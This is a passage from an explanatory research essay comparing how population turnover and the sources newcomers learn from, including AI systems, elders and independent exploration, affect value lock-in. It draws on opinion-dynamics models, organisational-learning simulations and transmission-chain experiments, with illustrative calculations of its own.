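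Turnover also makes it harder for a single group to form. Carletti and colleagues varied how random meetings between people were. When meetings were not random enough, people met only others like themselves and the population divided into several groups. Forming a single group took more than six times as much randomness in a population that lost one person per 100 meetings as in a closed one.

### Groups can outlast their members

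However, some patterns can persist despite turnover. *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (Grauwin and Jensen, 2012) presents a model in which groups of like-minded people survive much longer than any of their members.

Grauwin and Jensen began with a bounded-confidence model, in which people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a set amount. In a closed population, this produces several separate groups that stop changing. These groups are permanent only because the cut-off is unrealistically sharp. When Grauwin and Jensen gave people with very different opinions a small chance of influencing each other, the closed population always reached consensus.

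This is because averaging can never produce an opinion more extreme than the ones it combines, so the highest opinion in the population can only fall and the lowest can only rise. As long as any two groups have some chance of interacting, the distance between the extremes will eventually disappear. This may take a very long time, because the wait grows exponentially with the distance between the groups. With a noise setting of 0.2 in the formula, increasing that distance from three tolerances to four multiplies the wait by about 150.

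Turnover changes the outcome because newcomers arrive with random opinions. Those whose opinions are close to a group's soon join it, so the group gains new members as it loses old ones. Others start between groups or far from all of them, which counteracts the tendency of groups to merge. In simulations with 100 people and a tolerance of 0.05, an average member stayed for about 1,000 rounds, while the groups lasted far longer. A group's membership changed completely and its average opinion drifted, but the group remained recognisable.

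The number of groups depends on how long people stay compared with how long groups take to merge. If three groups would merge into two well within one person's stay, but two would take many times longer than a stay to merge into one, the population settles into two groups. If the last two groups also merge quickly compared with a stay, the population forms one group and reaches near-consensus. If people stay for less than about 100 rounds, they leave before becoming similar to anyone, and no groups form.

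Turnover in this model prevents the permanent consensus that a closed population would reach, but a division of opinion can still persist. The two lasting groups show that a pattern of opinion can outlast the people who hold those opinions, though this is not value lock-in because neither view is marginal. Grauwin and Jensen connect this persistence to the sociologist Georg Simmel's 1898 argument that social groups persist because one generation replaces another gradually. They also caution that the analogy with real societies may mislead, since real opinions have little in common with numbers between 0 and 1.

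Each group also needs newcomers with opinions close to its own to replace the members who leave. In the model, newcomers' opinions are spread evenly across the whole scale, so every group can recruit. If all newcomers started near one group, the others would shrink as their members left.

### Adding turnover to the lock-in model

The models discussed so far include neither AI nor growing confidence. Qiu and colleagues' model includes both, but its membership is fixed. The calculation below adds turnover to their equations as an illustration, and is not a published result.

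In the closed version, lock-in occurs when the factor per round trip, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, exceeds 1. Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI.

Now suppose that every round has three stages. People consult the AI and form their beliefs. A share d of them then leaves, and newcomers with no measurements and no belief take their places. Finally, the AI learns from everyone present. The newcomers have no confidence to pass on, so the AI receives only a share 1 − d of what it would have received from the original members. The expected threshold becomes

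(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × (1 − d) = 1.

With N = 101 and both trust values at 0.11, the closed factor is 1.21. To bring it down to 1, d must be 1 − 1/1.21, or about 17 per cent. More than one person in six would have to be replaced in every round for the population to escape lock-in. The required share rises quickly with trust:

| Trust in each direction | Factor without turnover | Share to replace per round | Average stay at that rate |
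|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1.10 | 9% | 10.8 rounds |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 17% | 5.8 rounds |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | 56% | 1.8 rounds |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 75% | 1.3 rounds |
| 0.50 | 25.00 | 96% | 1.04 rounds |

Whether these shares are realistic depends on how long a round takes. If a round lasts one year and 2 per cent of people are replaced each year, the factor falls only from 1.21 to 1.19. Over 50 rounds, a unit of confidence would grow about 5,000-fold instead of 13,800-fold, and early evidence would still dominate. If a round lasts ten years, about 18 per cent of people are replaced per round, just enough to escape lock-in. Ordinary births and deaths therefore make less difference the faster an AI learns from its users. The users of a single chatbot may come and go much faster than a society replaces its members, but people who stop using it still have values and influence others.

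In the closed model, the shared belief gets ever closer to the truth once the population escapes lock-in. In the open model, people take their measurements with them when they leave, so neither private evidence nor confidence in the shared belief grows without limit, and the belief keeps moving around the truth instead of settling on it. New evidence can still correct a mistake, but the population never becomes certain that the mistake is gone.

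Falling below the threshold also doesn't restore a diversity of views. The newcomers in this calculation lower everyone's confidence because they contribute nothing at first, not because they bring alternative views. A population just below the threshold could remain nearly unanimous while being easier to persuade.

### Why the order of events matters

In this calculation, turnover helps only because the AI learns from newcomers before they consult it. In the equations of Qiu and colleagues, a person's belief at each step consists of their own measurements and the AI's latest report. If newcomers consulted the AI before it learned from them, they would therefore get as much confidence from it after one consultation as someone who had used it for years.

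The AI then gets back the full amount, and the factor stays at 1.21 no matter how many people are replaced. Even if everyone were replaced every round, confidence in the old belief would keep growing. The newcomers would have fewer measurements of their own than the people they replaced, so they would have less evidence to oppose it.

Real newcomers probably fall between these two cases. A child forms some views before using a chatbot and others afterwards, and a developer may collect data from a new user at any stage. The share d in the threshold should therefore count only the newcomers the AI learns from before influencing them, who may be far fewer than all newcomers.

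The same turnover rate can have different effects depending on where newcomers' values come from. In the models of Hendrickx and Martin and of Carletti and colleagues, those values come from outside the population and don't depend on its current members, so enough replacements will always bring the average to the newcomers' values. In the lock-in calculation, newcomers start with no beliefs, and most of what they come to believe is what the AI learned from the people before them.

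Under Carletti and colleagues' equation, the average of the population that starts at 0.1 rises to about 0.45 after 100 events if each event replaces two people in a hundred with newcomers who average 0.5. If the newcomers instead take their values from an AI that reports the current average, they also average 0.1, and the population's average is still 0.1 when the last of its original members has left.

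## Which matters more, the rate of replacement or the source newcomers learn from?

In the long run, the source matters more. If adults keep the values they acquired as newcomers, the turnover rate determines how fast a population changes, and the sources newcomers learn from determine which values it ends up with. A small model, made to illustrate this comparison and not a published result, shows why. Changing its assumptions shows when the rule fails.

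### A model with three sources

In a large population, a share x holds value A and everyone else holds value B. Adults never change their minds. Each year, newcomers replace a random share d of the population. A newcomer learns from an AI with probability a, copies a random elder with probability e, or explores independently with probability m, so a + e + m = 1.

The AI passes on A with probability g(x), which may depend on how many people hold A. An explorer arrives at A with probability s. Next year's share, x′, is therefore

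x′ = (1 − d)x + d[a g(x) + e x + m s].

The first term counts the people who stay, and the second counts the newcomers. The share stops changing when x′ = x, which requires

d[a g(x) + e x + m s − x] = 0.

Since d multiplies everything on the left, it cancels as long as there is any turnover. The share of the population holding A stops changing when newcomers hold A in the same proportion as the people they replace, however many arrive each year. If d is zero, the share stays at its starting value, whatever that is.

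Because 1 − e = a + m, the condition also simplifies to

a[g(x) − x] = m(x − s).

The left side is the AI's pull away from what people already hold, and the right side is the pull of exploration back towards s. Elders appear on neither side because they pass on the existing mixture. Their weight affects how long the population takes to settle, but where it settles depends only on the ratio of a to m.

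### Four populations with the same turnover

Suppose newcomers replace 2 per cent of the population each year (d = 0.02). Of these newcomers, 60 per cent learn from the AI (a = 0.6), 30 per cent from elders (e = 0.3) and 10 per cent by exploring (m = 0.1). Half of the explorers arrive at A (s = 0.5).

A mirroring AI passes on A in the same proportion as people hold it, so g(x) = x and the population ends at an even split. It gets there very slowly because only the explorers bring in anything new. The distance from the even split shrinks by d × m, or 0.2 per cent, a year and halves in about 346 years.

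An AI frozen at A always passes on A, so g(x) = 1. The share of the population holding A approaches 0.65/0.7, or 92.9 per cent, and its distance from that level halves about every 49 years.

When 60 per cent of people hold A, an amplifying AI with g(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²) passes on A 69 per cent of the time. With this AI, the population settles at one of two stable end points, where about 92 or 8 per cent hold A, depending on which value is more common at the start.

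If all newcomers explore independently, the population again returns to an even split, but its distance from that split halves in about 34 years. The table also gives the times for a population with twice the turnover.

| What newcomers learn from | Long-run share holding A | Years to halve the distance, 2% turnover | Years to halve the distance, 4% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring AI, elders and exploration | 50% | 346 | 173 |
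| AI frozen at A, elders and exploration | 92.9% | 49 | 24 |
| Amplifying AI, elders and exploration | 92% or 8% | 59, once close to the end point | 29, once close to the end point |
| Exploration only | 50% | 34 | 17 |

Doubling turnover halves every time in the table, apart from rounding, and does not change any end point. In simulations by Carletti and colleagues, the share of people replaced likewise affected the pace but not the end point.

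The source newcomers learn from also affects how fast the population returns to an even split. At 2 per cent turnover, the return is ten times as fast when all newcomers explore as when only a tenth do. With a mirroring AI, the speed depends on the product of the turnover rate and the share of newcomers who explore, so doubling either has the same effect.

This matters to anyone who cares more about the next century than the distant future. Suppose 95 per cent of people hold A today. With a mirroring AI and 2 per cent turnover, about 87 per cent still hold it after 100 years, so A remains dominant long after nearly all the original members have gone. Doubling turnover lowers the figure to 80 per cent. Having all newcomers explore, with turnover still at 2 per cent, lowers it to 56 per cent.

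A mirroring AI affects the average in the same way elders do. If all the newcomers who now learn from it copied elders instead, the long-run share and the time to reach it would stay the same. Such an AI changes the average only if it displaces exploration. If m fell from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, the time to halve a deviation would double to about 693 years.

### When a small majority grows

The amplifying AI in the example uses a function from research on conformity. Kunst and Mesoudi's *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) gives the probability that a person adopts trait A as x^f/(x^f + (1 − x)^f), where f measures how disproportionately people follow the majority. Plain copying has f = 1. The example uses f = 2, which Kunst and Mesoudi describe as moderately strong conformity.

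To see when amplification can produce lock-in, start near an even split. Suppose that s = 0.5, that the AI treats A and B alike, and that the share holding A is 0.5 + y, where y is small. Let k be the slope of g at the even split, which for this function equals f. The share of AI-taught newcomers who hold A is then about 0.5 + ky. Among those who copy elders it is 0.5 + y, and among explorers it is 0.5. Newcomers as a whole are ahead of an even split by (ak + e)y, so next year's lead is

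y′ = [1 + d(a(k − 1) − m)]y.

The lead grows if

a(k − 1) > m.

The left side is the extra support that amplification gives to the majority, and the right side is the support that exploration takes away. Turnover affects how quickly the lead changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks. In the example, a(k − 1) is 0.6 and m is 0.1, so a small lead grows by 1 per cent a year and doubles in about 70 years.

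Kunst and Mesoudi show that even weak conformity, with f = 1.1, eventually spreads the initially more common trait to everyone. In the three-source model with a = 0.6 and m = 0.1, conformity that weak would not have this effect, because a(k − 1) would be only 0.06, which is less than m, and exploration would restore the even split. To prevent that, the slope k would have to exceed about 1.17.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee lock-in, which requires the alternatives to be marginal. At a slope of 1.2, the population settles with about 72 per cent on one side and 28 per cent on the other. For the amplifying AI with f = 2, the stable end points are

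x = ½ ± ½√[(a − m)/(a + m)].

By this formula, the minority falls below 10 per cent only if newcomers are more than about 4.6 times as likely to learn from the AI as to explore.

The condition also covers only lock-in that develops from a nearly even split, where either value could win. An AI frozen at A has a slope of zero, yet it keeps almost 93 per cent of the population at A.

Physicists have found a similar threshold in the noisy voter model, in which people copy each other at random and sometimes change their opinions independently. *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model* (2018) adds a parameter α for people's resistance to copying an opposing opinion, with α = 1 for plain copying. If α is above 1, one opinion can stay ahead in a population of any size as long as the rate of independent change, in the model's units, is below 2^(−α) × (α − 1), which is one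 quarter when α = 2. With plain copying, the critical rate is 1/N for N people, so it approaches zero as the population grows.

The noisy voter model has a closed population, but its mathematics also applies to an open one. The number of people who hold A rises by one whether somebody who holds B switches to A or dies and is replaced by a newcomer who holds A.

### Adults who keep learning

The turnover rate cancels out because the three-source model changes only through newcomers. If adults also reconsider their values, the result depends on which sources they consult.

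Suppose first that 5 per cent of adults reconsider each year and draw on the same mixture of sources as newcomers. An adult who reconsiders has the same effect as a newcomer, so the population behaves as if turnover were 6.9 per cent instead of 2 per cent. With a mirroring AI, a deviation from an even split halves in 100 years instead of 346, but the population still ends at that split.

Now suppose that adults and newcomers use different sources. Among newcomers, 90 per cent copy elders, 10 per cent explore and none learn from the AI. Each year, 1 per cent of adults consult the amplifying AI with f = 2 and adopt the value it passes on. At 2 per cent turnover, there are 49 staying adults for every newcomer, so 0.49 adults learn from the AI per newcomer. This is well above the 0.1 who explore, and the population settles with about 91 per cent on one side. At 10 per cent turnover, there are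 only nine staying adults per newcomer, and 0.09 of them learn from the AI. Exploration now outweighs amplification, and the population returns to an even split.

In general, if a share c of adults learn from the AI each year, its effective weight rises from a to

a + c(1 − d)/d.

Turnover changes the end point when the AI mainly influences people already in the population. The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues works this way, so its threshold still depends on turnover. But a turnover of 10 per cent a year is far too high to be realistic for a society.

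Most research on lifelong learning varies whom people learn from more than the rate of replacement. Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman (2019), in *The life history of learning*, divide a population into five age classes, from infancy to old age, and let people learn in all but the last. They compare learning patterns observed among Aka foragers and neighbouring farmers in central Africa with two extremes, in which people learn from non-parents mostly early or mostly late in life. After 5,000 steps, the share of people with a new trait depends on these patterns and on how reliably people learn from parents and from others. The results support the importance of sources, but the trait also affects births or survival, and people who acquire it never lose it, so its final share does not depend on learning alone.

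Adults may also become more or less willing to change a view the longer they have held it. According to *Analytical and numerical treatment of continuous ageing in the voter model* (2022), when the noisy voter model includes this effect, the amount of independent change needed for lasting disagreement rather than near-consensus no longer shrinks as the population grows. Even a very large population may then need a substantial amount of independent change to stay divided.

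### Chance in finite populations

The equations so far describe averages, which are a good guide only if the population is large. In a village of 20 people, three newcomers in a row might happen to copy elders who hold A, and later newcomers would then have more holders of A to copy. Such chance changes are called neutral drift because they occur even when nobody prefers one value to the other.

Without exploration, drift eventually makes everyone alike. *Neutral evolution* (Blythe 2011) reviews many models of copying in language and finds that they lead to the same equation, under which every variant but one dies out. If variants A and B start with equal shares, each is equally likely to take over. A's expected share therefore stays at 50 per cent, although in every population it ends at 0 or 100 per cent and remains there.

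The time this takes follows from a formula in Kazakevičius and Kononovicius (2025), in *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model*. In the terms of the three-source model, a population of N people who start evenly split and only copy becomes unanimous after an average of about

0.69 × N/d years.

With 2 per cent turnover, this is about 3,500 years for 100 people and 35 million years for a million. Turnover again sets the speed of drift, but drift alone poses little threat to diversity in a large population whose members copy one another independently.

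With exploration, the population never stays unanimous for good. Its share of As keeps fluctuating, and in the long run the probability of finding it near a given x is approximately proportional to

x^(ε − 1) × (1 − x)^(ε − 1).

This is a beta distribution, the standard result for neutral drift with innovation. Its shape depends on ε, the strength of independent change relative to copying. If explorers are equally likely to arrive at A or B, and the AI mirrors people or is absent, then

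ε = N × m/[2(1 − m)].

The turnover rate cancels here too, because it speeds up copying and exploration equally. If ε is below 1, the population spends most of its time close to unanimity and occasionally swings from one value to the other. If ε is above 1, an even split is the most likely state. When 10 per cent of newcomers explore, ε is N/18, so it reaches 1 at a population of 18. At that rate of exploration, the standard deviation of the share holding either value is about 15 percentage points in a population of 100 and less than 0.2 points in a population of a million.

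These figures apply to a population in which anyone can copy anyone. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) shows that the critical amount of exploration depends on who is connected to whom, but confirms that it shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

### One answer for everyone

Chance has a much larger effect on which traits spread if many newcomers learn from the same source. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, measure this with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which drift, or change due to chance, would be equally strong. If each generation learns from R randomly chosen role models, the effective size is R no matter how many people there are, so it is 1 if everyone learns from one person.

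A mirroring AI can therefore match elders on average and still reduce diversity more than they do. Suppose that 60 per cent of people hold A. An AI that answers each newcomer separately, giving A to 60 per cent of them, causes no more drift than elders do. Another AI might give all its users in a given year the same answer, with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B. Over many years it would mirror the population equally well, but the newcomers within each year would vary far less.

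In the three-source model with a = 0.6, m = 0.1 and 2 per cent turnover, an AI that draws one answer a year for everybody makes the share fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, even in an infinitely large population. At 4 per cent turnover, the standard deviation rises to about 13 points because each answer reaches twice as many people. Faster turnover therefore makes the fluctuations larger when newcomers share an answer, but the average still tends to 50 per cent.

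Kandler, Fogarty and Karsdorp (2023), in *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission*, come closest to directly comparing the effect of turnover with the effect of whom newcomers learn from. They simulate 100,000 people, each with a fixed chance of dying at every time step. Each newcomer copies a cultural variant from somebody at random or, with a probability of 0.0005, invents a new one. When newcomers can copy anyone, raising the chance of death from 2 to 10 per cent increases the effective population size only from 50,392 to 52,632, and the mixture of variants hardly changes.

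When newcomers can copy only the people who entered one step earlier, the effective size at 2 per cent turnover falls to 2,000. This restriction reduces the effective size roughly 25-fold, whereas a fivefold change in turnover without it made a difference of about 4 per cent. Turnover also matters under the restriction. At 10 per cent, newcomers have 10,000 recent entrants to copy instead of 2,000, and the effective size rises to 10,000. Higher turnover preserves more variety here because it gives newcomers more people to copy.

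Restricting newcomers to older role models can also reduce variety. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, populations in which people learned only from their elders became more uniform than others when the potential for cultural change was high. When it was low, the choice of role models made no clear difference.

An AI may lose variety before it passes anything on. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a series of simple word-prediction models, each on text that the previous one had generated. When the series started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the training text kept only 20 per cent of its rare words after 12 generations. It kept 49 per cent when fresh human text made up 10 per cent of every training set. Neutral drift accurately predicted both figures, and the fresh text had the same role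 as exploration in the three-source model. Drift was less accurate for a pretrained language model, which kept 59 per cent of its rare words after ten generations, compared with a predicted 33 per cent. Le suggests that the model's original training kept resupplying them.

Minority values differ from rare words. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, object more generally to copying neutral models from genetics into the study of culture. They argue that researchers should first identify the sources of chance that are specific to human culture. The formulas for drift are therefore more useful for comparing turnover rates and the sources newcomers learn from than for predicting how many years a value will last.

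### Who leaves, and at what age

In the three-source model, every member is equally likely to leave each year, so some people stay for well over a century. But real mortality rises steeply with age. As an extreme case, suppose everyone stays for exactly 50 years, which keeps turnover at 2 per cent a year.

If everyone stays for 50 years instead of leaving at random, the population reaches the same end point sooner. The end point is the same because the population still settles only when newcomers resemble the people they replace. The change is faster because the average member acquired their value 25 years ago rather than 50. With a mirroring AI, a deviation halves in about 170 years instead of 346. If all newcomers explore, the old consensus disappears completely after 50 years.

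Blythe notes that variation by age also changes the time scale of the standard drift equation but not its form, as long as the proportion of people of each age stays constant.

The end point does move if mortality depends on the value itself. Suppose that people who hold A leave at a rate of 1.8 per cent a year and people who hold B at 2.2 per cent, so that they stay for about 56 and 45 years on average. With a mirroring AI and 10 per cent exploration, the population then ends with about 82 per cent holding A, instead of an even split. Exploration is too weak to offset even this difference, because elders and the AI both pass on the growing majority value. Doubling both departure rates would bring the population to 82 per cent sooner but wouldn't change that figure, which depends only on the ratio between the rates.

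## What happens when newcomers learn mainly from an AI?

When newcomers learn mainly from an AI, replacing people weakens a consensus only if the AI learns something new from the newcomers and passes it on. That depends on which people the AI learns from and what they do with its answers.

### An organisation that learns from its members

The closest older model is March's (1991) simulation of an organisation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Members learn from a shared code of norms and rules, and the code adapts to their beliefs in turn. Members never copy each other, so a recruit is much like a newcomer who learns only from an AI.

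In Jo's description of the original rules, reality is a list of statements that are each true or false. The code and each member may or may not hold a belief about each statement. At each step, a member who disagrees with the code about a statement adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, unless the code has none. The code learns only from members whose beliefs are closer to reality than its own, and it adopts the most common belief among them with another fixed probability.

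If nobody leaves, the members and the code become more alike until they have nothing left to learn from each other. Members who quickly conform to the code improve their beliefs at first, because the code is usually more accurate than they are. But they also abandon correct minority beliefs before the code can learn them. March concluded that such adaptation is likely to be effective in the short run but "self-destructive in the long run".

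Jo's simplified version has only one true-or-false question, which makes an exact solution possible. Let p be the probability that a member adopts the code's belief at each step, and q the probability that the code learns from a member who knows better. Suppose that the code is wrong and only one member is right. Each step then has three possible outcomes:

- The code learns the right answer, with probability q, and everyone eventually adopts it.
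- The member conforms before the code learns, with probability p(1 − q), and the right answer disappears for good.
- Neither changes, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the next step offers the same chances again.

The probability that the organisation ends up correct is therefore

q/(p + q − pq).

If q is 0.5, this probability is 0.91 when members conform slowly (p = 0.1) and 0.53 when they conform quickly (p = 0.9). The size of the organisation doesn't affect it, because the code has nothing to learn from the other members.

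It also helps if members conform at different speeds. Suppose two members know the right answer and q is still 0.5. By Jo's solution, the organisation ends up correct 76 per cent of the time if p is 0.5 for both of them, but 91 per cent of the time if p is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The slower member holds the right answer long enough for the code to learn it. If an AI learned in the same way, a few people who were slow to accept its answers could protect a minority belief better than if everyone were moderately cautious.

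### What turnover adds

In the open version of Jo's model, a recruit with a random belief replaces each member with probability u at every step, so an organisation can recover a right answer that it has lost. Once the code has learned it, the code never goes back, because it learns only from members who know better. In the long run, the expected share of members who are right is

[p + (½ − p)u]/[p + (1 − p)u].

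Jo derives this for an organisation with a single member. The same formula holds for any number of members, because each member learns from the code independently once the code is right. The table compares it with the closed organisation that starts with one correct member, again with q = 0.5.

| How quickly members conform | No turnover | 1% turnover per step | 10% turnover per step |
|---|---|---|---|
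| Slowly (p = 0.1) | 91% | 95% | 74% |
| Quickly (p = 0.9) | 53% | 99% | 95% |

With a little turnover, quick conformity helps the organisation instead of harming it. Quick conformity destroys knowledge that nobody in the closed organisation can replace, but recruits to the open one keep bringing that knowledge back, and conformity then spreads it. Too much turnover is harmful because many members are then recruits who have not yet learned from the code. If everyone left at every step, only half of the members would be right.

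Recovery can also be quick. In an organisation of 40 with 1 per cent turnover, a recruit with the right answer arrives about once every five steps. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, each such recruit has roughly a 53 per cent chance of teaching the code before conforming, so the organisation typically recovers in about ten steps.

Turnover matters more when reality changes. Jo calculates that, in a one-member organisation where p and q are both 0.5, the best turnover rate is about 11 per cent per step if reality has a 1 per cent chance per step of taking a new random value. The best rate rises to about 26 per cent if that chance is 10 per cent. According to AcaWiki's *Exploration and exploitation in organizational learning*, organisations in March's own simulation of a changing world that socialised their members at all were doomed unless turnover brought in new ideas. *Exploration and Exploitation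 Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the simulation, also reports that low turnover is beneficial and offsets some of the harm from fast socialisation.

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) simulates organisations in which people and machine-learning systems both contribute knowledge. In the simulations, these systems can reduce an organisation's need for people to look for new ideas. People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped but could do harm under certain conditions. Relying on machine knowledge could help in a changing environment, but only with heavy initial investment and good coordination between people and machines.

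A company may benefit from leaving exploration to machines if it can check the results. Doing the same with values could be harmful, because independent exploration brings back alternatives that a population has lost.

### Without a right answer

March's code learns only from members whose beliefs are closer to the truth than its own. No AI has this advantage when it learns values. A company can sometimes identify such people by their results, but there is no such test for values. AI developers do select the text and human ratings that their models learn from, but they rely on their own judgement of which views are good.

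A small calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much this advantage contributes. Suppose that the code copies a randomly chosen member with probability q, whether or not that member knows better. The rest of Jo's closed model stays the same. Score the dissenter's value as 1 and the majority's as 0, and take an average in which the code has weight p and the members together have weight q. Learning does not change this average in expectation, and it must end at 0 or 1. Its starting level is therefore the probability that a lone dissenter among N members eventually persuades everyone:

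q/[N(p + q)].

With 40 members and q = 0.5, the probability falls from 91 to 2.1 per cent if members conform slowly, and from 53 to 0.9 per cent if they conform quickly. A dissenter with a harmful value would have the same chance as one with a good value.

Turnover also loses part of its benefit, because recruits with random values would still restore alternatives but nothing would make the organisation keep the better ones. March's model therefore supports the claim that turnover can break a mistaken consensus, but only if newcomers bring something the AI lacks. It gives no reason to expect values to improve as a result.

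### Asking for advice or asking for the answer

How newcomers use an AI also affects how much variety they retain. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using AI as a complement and as a substitute in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. For example, a student might ask AI for suggestions before writing an essay (complement) or have it write the essay (substitute). Zhong and colleagues assume that both uses make learners more accurate and more alike, and that substitution does both more strongly.

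The analysis builds on a 2004 model by Joseph Henrich of how skills improve over generations. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person available, whose skill is z. The learner's resulting skill is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. Its most likely value is z − α, where α is the typical error, and its spread is β. Most learners fall short of the person they copy, but a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. Progress therefore depends on rare successes, which require variation in learners' results.

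The average learner reaches about

z − α + 0.58β,

while the best of N learners reaches, on average, about

z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

For example, let α be 3, β be 1 and N be 1,000. In the main comparison by Zhong and colleagues, complementary use reduces error by 20 per cent and spread by 5 per cent, while substitution reduces both by 50 per cent. Applied to these starting values, the formulas give the following results:

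| Use of AI | Average learner compared with the person copied | Best of 1,000 learners compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 below | 4.5 above |
| Complement | 1.9 below | 4.7 above |
| Substitute | 1.2 below | 2.2 above |

The average learner does best with an AI substitute, but the next generation then learns from a less skilled model. The loss is larger in a big population because the more people try, the more the best result depends on how widely results vary. Zhong and colleagues also found that substitution slows progress more in larger populations.

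They ran each simulation 100 times, starting with 10 per cent of people using AI and allowing others to adopt it. Populations with AI substitutes had higher median skill at first, but those with complements overtook them after 18 generations. The timing depends on the settings. In the example above, where everyone uses AI from the start, populations with complements are ahead by the second generation.

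However, people in the model do not choose the option that is better for later generations. They are more likely to copy another person's use of AI if that person is more skilled than they are. A substitute user tends to outperform a complement user who learns from the same role model, so substitution spreads. In a population where everyone can meet everyone else, only substitution survives.

Separating people into groups can change this outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups, one starting without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. When 85 per cent of encounters took place within a group, complementary use gradually spread to all three, whereas without boundaries substitution took over everywhere. The boundaries gave the group with complement users time to benefit from its variety before substitution could take over, and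 members of the other groups then copied its more successful practice.

It is less clear how strong the boundaries must be. The 85 per cent example comes from one simulation, but in a comparison that repeated each setting 100 times, complementary use spread only above about 90 per cent. The settings printed for the 85 per cent example may also contain a mistake. They give both kinds of use the same reduction in error, which would remove the individual advantage of substitution under the model's equations.

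Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation. It also assumes a single AI with fixed effects, although developers might respond to growing uniformity by making their systems' answers more varied. They recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a variety of specialised models.

Variety is useful in this model because people can recognise which results are better, but they have no comparable way to rank values. The model's assumption about variety may still apply to values. Newcomers who let an AI state their views for them will probably hold more similar views than those who use it to test and develop their own. The individual advantage may also apply, since adopting a ready-made opinion takes less effort than forming an independent one, even if it harms later generations.

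### Machine solutions in chains of human learners

People who learn from an AI also teach each other, so its influence depends partly on what they pass on. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from the previous one and provides the example for the next. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change as people retell them, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). Later researchers used it to show how structured languages can emerge and how names for colours come to follow patterns found across cultures.

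In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) placed an algorithm in such chains. Participants saw a network of six nodes, with two possible moves from each, and had 15 seconds to enter a path of eight moves. Each move gained 20 or 140 points or lost 20 or 100. Before choosing, they watched the previous player's path and saw its score.

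People tend to reject paths with a large loss, even when larger gains would follow. The algorithm had the opposite tendency, but its designers tuned it to score about as well as a person overall. It played second in 800 chains of eight players, and another 800 matching chains contained only people. The 177 participants each played many different networks and never knew whether the player before them was human.

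The algorithm's influence soon disappeared. On networks where people's fear of losses lowered their scores, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the human-only chains. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Brinkmann and colleagues found no gain after that.

One reason is that people copied the algorithm less. An exploratory analysis implies that they copied about 17 per cent fewer of its moves than of a human player's moves with the same score. Since participants did not know which players were machines, they must have been reacting to the solutions themselves. People in the human-only chains also copied fewer moves from paths with large losses. This fits earlier experiments that Brinkmann and colleagues discuss. When no version worked better than another, the chains in those experiments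 settled on what people were already inclined to do, regardless of where the chains started.

A later experiment produced more lasting effects. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people for 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three machines took part in the first generation, and all later players were human. Players again moved through a network, but the best strategy was to accept several losses of 50 points to reach repeated rewards of 400. Always taking the largest immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, while the best path earned 2,650.

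From the second generation onwards, players saw the average scores of five people or machines from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They then watched and repeated their chosen player's solutions, practised the same networks alone, and recorded solutions to new networks for the next generation.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that included machines, at least some people learned it in the generation right after the machines. The strategy survived in every later generation in 9 of these populations and disappeared in the other 6. In the last generation, people in these 15 populations still scored about 229 points more on average than people in the human-only ones.

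In the generation after the machines, 90 per cent of players chose a machine to learn from. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the machines' strategy. People can therefore learn from a chain of teachers that began with an AI without keeping what the AI taught, so counting how many newcomers learn from AI cannot show which values will last.

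The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results. In 2022, each person had one predecessor and saw one solution, from an algorithm no better than a person overall. In 2025, people could choose the most successful of five predecessors, practise with that player's solutions and learn a clearly better general strategy. A simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues suggests that choice matters. Machines helped later generations when learners chose the most successful predecessor, but not when they learned from one picked at random.

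Values have no visible score, so the conditions of 2025 are harder to meet. People might instead choose an AI because it seems knowledgeable, and then adopt its values along with its facts. Neither experiment tested this. In both, the experimenters set the goal, and people changed only how they pursued it.

The machines also appeared in only one generation, whereas newcomers can now consult an AI throughout their lives. In the simulation that accompanied the 2022 experiment, chains with a single algorithm always returned to the level of human-only chains, but the effect lasted when algorithms appeared at random throughout a chain. A continuing source can keep a value common even if people would soon lose it on their own, as the AI frozen at A does in the three-source model.

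The participants were also adults with established habits, including the fear of losses that worked against the algorithm. Children have fewer established views. Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that people favour new ideas that fit what they have already learned. If so, a child who learns an AI's view first may later judge an elder's view by it, and the AI's influence could last longer than it did in these experiments.

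### Do deployed models mirror, amplify or freeze values?

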